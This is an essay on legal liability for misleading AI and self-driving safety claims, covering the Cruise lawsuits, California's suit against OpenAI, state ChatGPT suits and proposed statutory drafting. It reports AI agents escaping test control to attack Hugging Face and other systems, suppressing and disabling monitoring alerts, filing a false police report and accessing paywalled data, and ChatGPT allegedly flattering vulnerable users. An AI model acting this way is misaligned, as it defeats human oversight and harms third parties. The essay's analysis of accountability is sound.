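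The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it had given incomplete information and then made misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. The penalty was the maximum allowed, $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). At that rate, hiding the dragging for a year would have cost Cruise about $2.7 million.

NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to pay money and to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge whether its cars were safe. Cruise also had to say which results would require it to cut back its operations. A case about a false report therefore led to a duty to disclose information that Cruise would probably not have volunteered.

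### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

GM's investors sued over the account of the crash and over earlier claims about the technology. Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss on March 28, 2025, according to the investors' lawyers (Labaton Keller Sucharow, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*). She decided only which statements could plausibly have been false, and a trial would have to establish whether they were false.

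The ruling, which appears in FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, turned on how each phrase could be tested.

| Phrase | Could it plausibly have been false? | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Level 4" | Yes, by comparison with an engineering standard | Survived against Cruise and two of its executives, but not against GM or its executives |
| "The human out of the loop" | Yes, because remote operators helped the cars | Dismissed, because the investors had not shown that the speaker knew or was reckless |
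| "Fully driverless" | No, given how the companies had explained it | Dismissed |
| "Safer than a human driver" | The investors offered no figures for human drivers | Dismissed |
| The car stopped after the impact | Yes, because Cruise left out the dragging | Survived against Cruise and its former chief executive |

The engineering standard requires a Level 4 system to do all of the driving itself within the conditions it is designed for. When the system cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic or blocked emergency vehicles. If the allegations are true, the cars failed both requirements.

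No standard defined "fully driverless", so the judge looked at how GM and Cruise had used the term. They had repeatedly explained that it meant there was no driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators. The investors alleged that Cruise had 1.5 support workers for every vehicle, but that was consistent with having no driver in the car.

This result differs from puffery, although the two can look similar to a company deciding what to publish. "Fully driverless" was specific enough to be false, and one car with a safety driver might have refuted it. The legal claim failed because the companies had told investors what they meant by the phrase. A developer that writes "we monitor every test run" could protect itself in the same way by explaining that software does the monitoring and that nobody watches live.

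The investors' challenge to Cruise's claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver" failed because the judge had no baseline for human driving. The investors had plenty of examples of the cars driving erratically, but these did not show whether people drove any better. An investor who wanted to challenge the claim that a new AI model is "safer than its predecessor" would likewise need results for both models on the same test.

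Which claims survived depended on who had read the internal reports. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, and Wayne West, its chief operating officer, allegedly received monthly figures on how often remote operators stepped in. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and received updates, but the claims against her failed because the investors could not connect her to those figures. The claims against Dan Ammann, the executive who had said the human was "out of the loop", failed for the same reason.

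Some of the best evidence came from Cruise itself, which had hired a law firm to investigate its response to the crash and published the findings. According to that report, Vogt had insisted on approving every video and media statement, and he and other executives kept to their account after learning about the dragging. Federal prosecutors counted the investigation and its publication in Cruise's favor, but the investors used the same report to show scienter. A company that investigates itself honestly may therefore reduce its criminal liability while increasing its liability to investors.

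The investors' case narrowed in February 2026, when the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. Kim (2026) reported in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* that at the end of May the investors were still asking the court to let them sue as a class.

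### California's suit against OpenAI

In the Cruise case, many agencies and plaintiffs brought separate proceedings over one event. California has instead put both grounds into a single lawsuit about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and the state sued on November 16.

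The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still use the Unfair Competition Law to bring claims under other statutes.

None of the allegations below has been proved. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer them one by one, so the last column matches each with the most relevant part of his reply in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

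| | What California alleges | What it must prove | What a court could order | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | The assurances were likely to deceive the public | Civil penalties and an end to the deception | It has been transparent, and has published technical and independent reports |
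| Conduct | It left out safeguards during testing, used a flawed test environment and ignored or missed warning signs | The practices were unlawful or unfair | Civil penalties and changes to how it tests | Every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards |
| Harm | Its agents attacked Hugging Face and others, and still endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer | OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Measures to end the danger, known as abatement | It has created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals |

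Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits could be the largest sum in the case but would be hard to calculate. A test run earns nothing by itself, so the state would have to connect how OpenAI tested its models with what the company later earned from selling them. The remedies named in the caption do not include damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover them.

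The deception claim requires the state to prove the least. California does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, that a customer relied on the assurances, or that the assurances caused the attack, but it does have to identify what OpenAI said. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the Attorney General paraphrases the assurances about strict control and constant oversight without quoting them, and the original wording could decide the issue. The state would have a strong basis for a case if OpenAI said "We monitor all test runs continuously," but OpenAI would have room to argue if it said "We apply appropriate oversight."

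OpenAI's account of how it discovered the attack helps the state. The company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight. But OpenAI could answer that its monitoring ran the whole time and failed to identify the attack in what it recorded. In that case, the claim of "constant" oversight might be true even though the claim of "strict control" was false. Logs would show whether the monitoring was running, and staff messages might show whether anyone saw an alert and dismissed it. Whether staff ignored a warning or missed it would also matter for the penalty, because judges consider how willful a violation was.

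The number of violations matters even more. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum penalty, at $2,500 each, would be $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each Californian who received a misleading assurance, and a million did, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have discretion over both the count and the amount, so these totals are only illustrations. But a penalty for statements can grow with the number of people who received them, unlike a penalty for incidents.

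The nuisance claim is harder to prove but would address the danger more directly. Hacking one company does not harm the whole community, so the state argues that OpenAI's tests threaten every connected computer system. It cites later discoveries, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases that held health information and an attack by OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. A judge who agrees could order OpenAI to change the testing itself, and editing its website would not be enough to comply.

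OpenAI's point about other laboratories is more useful against the harm claim than against the deception claim, because a false assurance is still false if other developers have the same difficulties. On the harm claim, if no developer can yet contain such agents reliably, OpenAI's precautions may have been as good as anyone's. The state could reply that a company that knows it cannot contain its agents should not run the test.

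### OpenAI's own words as evidence

California's complaint cites OpenAI's warnings as well as its reassurances. It alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the argument that the attack was foreseeable. According to Boone, the complaint also cites two recent disclosures. In early October, OpenAI announced that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

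Withholding such findings would leave a laboratory's older assurances uncorrected, so it is less safe than a lawyer at another laboratory might think. A company that has promised reliable monitoring and then discovers that its agents can switch the monitoring off has a stronger defense if it announces the problem than if a prosecutor finds it. Still, nothing in the complaint so far suggests that OpenAI has earned much credit for its candor.

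The state has struggled to get evidence beyond what OpenAI chose to release. It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and shared information. Suing should help the state, because California courts do not automatically suspend discovery while a defendant seeks dismissal, whereas federal courts generally do in investors' suits.

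In the Cruise case, regulators had a video, a fixed reporting form and a deadline, and another agency had seen footage that Cruise had not shown the DMV. But an AI company usually holds the only complete record of tests inside its laboratory. California can compare OpenAI's assurances with Hugging Face's records of the attack, but those records would show what the agents did after they got out, not who was supervising them beforehand.

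### Eight states and ChatGPT

The eight-state suits of October 2026 concern ChatGPT, which the public already uses. The states accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers about the chatbot's safety. According to Boone, they also say that it harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

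The states also allege that ChatGPT's manner is deceptive because the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. This extends the idea of a false statement beyond text that OpenAI wrote. The company can check each sentence of its safety pages, but it did not write each reassuring reply. A court could treat the manner as a misleading feature of the product, or decide that the complaint is really about defective design.

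The states have an advantage over families such as Adam Raine's because a deception claim does not require them to prove what caused a particular death or injury. They can compare what OpenAI told parents about its protections with internal tests of those protections. The injuries would help to show why OpenAI's statements mattered to consumers.

New Mexico had already used a similar approach against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and that the platforms were a public nuisance. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law, while the nuisance claim went to a judge separately. Splitting a case this way lets a state win its claim over misleading statements even if the court doubts that nuisance law applies to an online service.

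The Meta strategy is a better guide for the eight states than for California's case over Hugging Face. The states could obtain years of internal research from social media companies and send investigators onto the platforms posing as children. Investigators can test ChatGPT in much the same way, but they cannot do that with an unreleased model in a laboratory.

### A suit to prevent the next accident

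In November four nonprofit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on one of the laws in California's suit, but the plaintiffs seek only a court order, not money.

The plaintiffs begin with the Hugging Face intrusion and argue that it was not an isolated case. They cite press reports that several developers were investigating thousands of incidents in which models had acted without human control. Their examples include an attempt to break into a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to paywalled vote count data in Georgia. The footnotes attribute the last two to Anthropic's models. Most of these incidents did limited damage, and part of the plaintiffs' argument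 is that a judge should act before a worse one happens.

This tests whether liability can work before a disaster. In principle, a claim about a false statement can start as soon as someone makes the statement. Yet the crash prompted every proceeding against Cruise, and California sued OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Nobody outside either company had enough evidence earlier. In the Illumina case, however, an insider reported the security flaws before any breach, and the False Claims Act gave her a reason to do so. The nonprofits have no such insider in the examples they cite from the press, so they are relying on small accidents instead.

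They must first show that they have the right to sue. Unlike the Attorney General, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group that already campaigns on AI safety would need to show that the developers' conduct made it do work it would not otherwise have done.

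The plaintiffs' second obstacle is the order they want. An instruction to "test models safely" would be too vague to enforce, and a judge who wrote a more detailed one would have to decide how five different companies should contain their agents. California courts can decline to issue orders under this law when that would draw them into complex policy that lawmakers or a regulator could handle better. The developers can point to SB 53 and the bills in Congress as signs that lawmakers are already dealing with the subject. The plaintiffs' best answer may be to ask for a narrow order that a judge can check compliance with, such as a ban on running certain tests without live monitoring, instead of asking the court to decide how much risk is acceptable.

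## Drafting a rule that rewards precise and true claims

A court can punish a misleading safety claim, but only a legislature or a regulator can require developers to make precise ones. The choices involved in drafting such a rule depend on one another. In the $40 million safeguard example, higher fines mostly made developers vaguer until the law also required a precise answer.

### Fixed questions or free text

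SB 53 lets developers describe their safety practices largely in their own words. A drafter could instead give them a form with specific questions. The laboratory with the empty weekend desk would then have to state, for example, on how many days in March a test run took place with nobody watching, and that number could be checked against the staff roster.

A number can still mislead if the company leaves out how uncertain it is. In a report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI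 models, had read the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a form had asked for a best estimate and a range, readers would have seen this uncertainty.

The main argument against fixed measurements is that companies improve whatever the form measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing cars by crashing the driver's-side front corner into a barrier. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. Tests of AI models are much less mature than crash tests, so a statute that lists specific measurements could soon require the wrong ones. A drafter can reduce this problem by leaving the list to a regulator, making each question expire after two years unless the regulator renews it, and accepting "not tested" as an answer.

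### Who writes the standard

Dean Ball thinks technologists should lead because AI is changing so fast, and Gallagher reports that Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength. In contrast, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no standards to ensure that companies' commitments are good enough and no mechanism to verify that companies keep them.

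Ball's argument is strong against a legislature that wants to fix the score at which a model becomes too dangerous, but much weaker against a rule that makes each developer choose and publish its own score, because a law can let a developer decide how much risk to accept and still require it to state that decision as a number.

Accounting offers an alternative to rules that companies write for themselves. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit overseen by the SEC, writes the accounting rules for American companies. A similar body for AI could define terms such as "test run" and "monitor". The Cruise case suggests this would help plaintiffs, since "Level 4" was provable only because engineers outside the company had defined it.

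Such a board has weaknesses too. In 1994, under pressure from companies and the Senate, the accounting board abandoned a plan to make companies deduct the cost of stock options from their profits. It took another ten years to impose the rule. Precise rules can also make loopholes easier for companies to find. Enron kept debts off its books with the help of a rule that allowed this if outsiders supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital.

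Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed licensed private regulators. The government would choose the outcomes, and competing private bodies would develop the technical methods for achieving them. The FRONTIER Act would create something close to this for the largest developers. Each verifier would propose its own tests to the Commerce Department and explain how it would keep them up to date. FAI favors this over detailed standards in the statute because it draws on industry specialists' expertise. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the government couldn't just run the tests itself, because adequate ones don't exist yet.

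Competition among verifiers could easily go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the result. The bill would let the government revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, but the harm might already have happened by then.

The accounting model seems the best starting point for proving statements false. A shared definition of "monitor" would stay useful longer than any danger threshold, and developers or verifiers could keep setting the thresholds while the science is unsettled.

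### Ambiguous wording

When the Midas Project challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous and chose the interpretation that required less of the company. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

A statute could require courts to read ambiguous safety promises against the developer. California's Civil Code already treats contracts this way when other methods of interpretation fail. The rule would cost almost nothing to administer and would put the risk on the party that chose the words. But it wouldn't help with a promise to take "appropriate" measures, where the problem is less ambiguity than the discretion left to the developer. Companies might well replace unclear promises with discretionary ones. Judges may also hesitate to fine a company that had no fair warning of how they would read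 its promises.

The alternative is to make developers obtain a ruling before release. SEC staff do something similar when they tell a company whether they would recommend enforcement action over a planned transaction. A ruling would give everyone an answer in time, but the process needs expert staff, and somebody has to notice the ambiguity first. A simpler compromise is to let a developer rely on a narrow reading only if it published that reading before releasing the model.

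### Honest mistakes

SB 53's good-faith exception protects vague and precise statements equally. A drafter could limit it to claims that are specific enough to be proved false and whose basis the company recorded before publication. The FTC already expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

Suppose a communications officer checks the roster, keeps a copy and publishes "a person watched every test run in March". She and the laboratory would be protected if the roster was wrong. A colleague who wrote "we maintain strong oversight" would get no protection, but would seldom need any, because hardly anyone could prove him wrong. This exception therefore makes precise claims safer but does nothing to discourage vague ones, and it works best alongside a form that requires precise answers.

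Companies would also have a reason to fill the file with favorable evidence. The exception should apply only if the record includes all the contrary evidence known to the people who approved the statement, and if the company corrects mistakes promptly. American pilots already have a similar incentive, since they can usually avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation by reporting it to a NASA program within ten days.

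### Outside evaluators, auditors and employees

These rules achieve little if only the developer sees the records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

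Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The report includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

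The access still revealed a disagreement that the public would otherwise have missed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

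Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the most serious, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become damaging. A statute could prevent that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records, and a Commerce Department official could review redactions to the public report that seemed too broad. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

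How auditors are paid matters as much as what they can see. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, a bill that requires independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The FRONTIER Act would also require them, and would forbid developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor, who might be lenient to keep the contract.

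*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a possible remedy, tested with auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and spot-checked their work. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Spot checks of AI audits would be harder because few people could repeat the auditor's work, but a regulator could adopt random assignment and a central fund immediately.

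The drafter must also decide whether verifiers should be liable. The U.S. House bill would make a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim proved willful misconduct. Without some immunity, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, so few organizations might take the work. But the immunity removes most of the verifier's liability for harm. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its verification section sets no fine for doing so, so the main deterrent is the loss of a license.

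Evaluators also need records to inspect. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, on top of the reports SB 53 already requires. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that this "pushes more costs" onto smaller developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Limiting the monitoring requirement to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold would address much of his objection.

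Employees can report problems that an evaluator never thinks to look for. Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University complains that SB 53 places the burden on whistleblowers instead of holding companies accountable (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*). Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty would make that burden more reasonable. A 20% share of a $1 million penalty is $200,000, which may not compensate an AI researcher for a lost career, but the same share of an $80 million penalty is $16 million. Whistleblower protection should also cover anyone who handles the relevant records, including contractors and whoever draws up the roster.

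### The size of the penalty

A penalty deters a lie if it exceeds the company's gain from lying divided by the chance that investigators can prove the lie. In the illustration, a company required to answer precisely gained $40 million by lying, and investigators could prove half of the lies, so the penalty had to exceed $80 million. If they could prove only one in ten, it would have to exceed $400 million.

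A fixed penalty per violation is predictable but will be trivial for some companies. A penalty set as a share of revenue solves that problem, but it depends on the size of the company instead of the seriousness of the lie. At 0.1% of annual revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000 and one with $400 billion would pay $400 million, even if both had lied about the same safeguard.

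The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day gives a company a reason to correct a false statement quickly. But it could ruin a small developer, and once a company can't pay any more, further penalties give it no reason to correct the statement. A drafter could cap the penalty at three times what the developer gained or saved, use a daily amount when the gain can't be calculated, and let judges reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations.

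### Making a false statement count in an injury case

A drafter can also connect liability for false statements to liability for harm. If a developer falsely claimed to have a safeguard and someone suffered the kind of harm it should have prevented, the rule could require the developer to prove that the safeguard would have made no difference.

California's highest court did something similar in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). State law required hotels to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none. The Lone Palm Hotel did neither, and a father and his young son drowned in its pool with no witnesses. The court made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have said what happened. An unwatched test run leaves the same gap in the evidence. The court's reasoning doesn't depend on whether the victims had read a sign,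 so it could also help a company whose servers an agent wiped.

In the illustration, victims win half the time and a developer without the safeguard expects to pay them $30 million a year. If a false claim raised victims' chances of winning to 90%, a lying developer would expect to pay $54 million, and the extra $24 million would exceed the $20 million in sales from the lie. Installing the safeguard would then be the developer's best choice even with no fine for lying. If victims could prove the falsehood in only half of cases, the fine would have to exceed $6 million, compared with $30 million without the shifted burden.

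This would not solve the problem of disasters that cost more than the developer can pay. A developer with only $1 billion would lie if the fine was below $16 million and say nothing if it was higher. Shifting the burden also penalizes only companies that made a claim, so without a duty to answer, some would stop describing their safeguards.

The law can also reward truth. Connecticut bars punitive damages after a data breach if the business followed a recognized security standard, with an exception for gross negligence. Few reported decisions have tested that law, so its effect on security is unclear. One advantage is that victims still receive full compensation. A similar rule for AI could apply if an outside evaluator had confirmed the developer's claims before the accident.

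An AI statute should let the court that hears the injury case decide whether the developer's statement was false. Michigan's drug liability law shows the risk of leaving that decision to a regulator. From 1996 the state protected drug makers from most injury suits over approved drugs, unless they had misled the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found the fraud. That made the exception almost useless, and Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

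### Signs that a rule is failing

| Choice | What a regulator might notice |
|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Scores on the listed tests improve but incidents do not become rarer |
| Self-written standards | Each new version of a framework commits the developer to less |
| Licensed verifiers | Developers move to whichever verifier raises the fewest objections |
| Reading ambiguity against the developer | "May" and "where appropriate" replace "will" |
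| Protection for honest mistakes | The supporting files contain only favorable evidence |
| Outside checking | Evaluators never disagree with the company in public |
| Whistleblower protection | Journalists learn of problems before the regulator does |
| Penalties | Companies pay but leave the statement on their websites |
| Shifting the burden on causation | Developers stop naming particular safeguards |

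### A framework sentence, redrafted

Google's framework promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That left room for the dispute over Deep Think. A more precise version might read:

> We will run the benchmarks in Annex A on every changed version of a model before anyone outside the company can use it. If any score is at least five percentage points higher than it was for the last version we fully evaluated, we will also run every risk test in Annex B on the version we release, and publish the results on the day of release. A model also counts as a changed version if we change the computing power available for each answer. Changes to the annexes take effect after 90 days.

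If ARC-AGI-2 had been in Annex A, the Deep Think update would have required new risk tests, because its score was more than 50 points above Gemini 3 Pro's. Google couldn't have avoided the tests by releasing ten improvements of four points each, because the rule compares each release with the last full evaluation.

### A statutory clause, redrafted

The FRONTIER Act contains a ban on false statements that its sponsors' summary does not mention. In the report that accompanies a new model, a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" about a required subject or convey a false impression of it. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it adds little, because a company that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith. An employee who carelessly copied an old sentence about monitoring would not violate the ban at all. A replacement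 could combine several of the choices above:

> 1. A large frontier developer must answer each question on the disclosure form with a number, a date, "yes", "no" or "not tested", and identify the record that supports the answer.
> 2. A developer violates this section if an answer, or a statement on the same subject in its framework, system card or marketing, is false or misleading in a way that could affect the decision of a reasonable customer, investor or public official.
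> 3. A developer is not liable under paragraph 2 if it proves that the supporting record could have contradicted the statement, that a named employee reasonably relied on that record before publication, and that the developer corrected the error within 10 days of discovering it.
> 4. If a statement has two reasonable meanings, the court must apply the more protective one, unless the developer published the other meaning before releasing the model.
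> 5. A developer must keep each supporting record for five years. If it does not, the court must presume that the record would have contradicted the statement.
> 6. If a developer falsely claimed to use a safeguard, and a person suffers harm of a kind the safeguard should prevent, the developer must prove that the safeguard would not have prevented it.

Paragraph 2 specifies whose decisions matter, which SB 53 does not. The paragraph also excludes interviews and newspaper essays, where a ban on false statements would be hardest to defend under the First Amendment.

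A company could still evade the framework sentence in several ways:

- It could choose benchmarks on which its models already score 96%, so that a rise of five points is impossible.
- It could run the benchmarks carelessly, to keep the new score low.
- It could use a dangerous model only inside the company, which the sentence doesn't cover.
- It could weaken the annexes 90 days before a planned release.

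The statutory clause has gaps too:

- A roster may record who was supposed to be at the desk and not who was there.
- A developer could have a contractor run its riskiest tests and answer only for its own.
- Executives could save their most reassuring claims for interviews.
- After an accident, lawyers could argue that the missing safeguard was for a different kind of harm.
- A developer could skip the awkward tests and truthfully answer "not tested" to every question about them.
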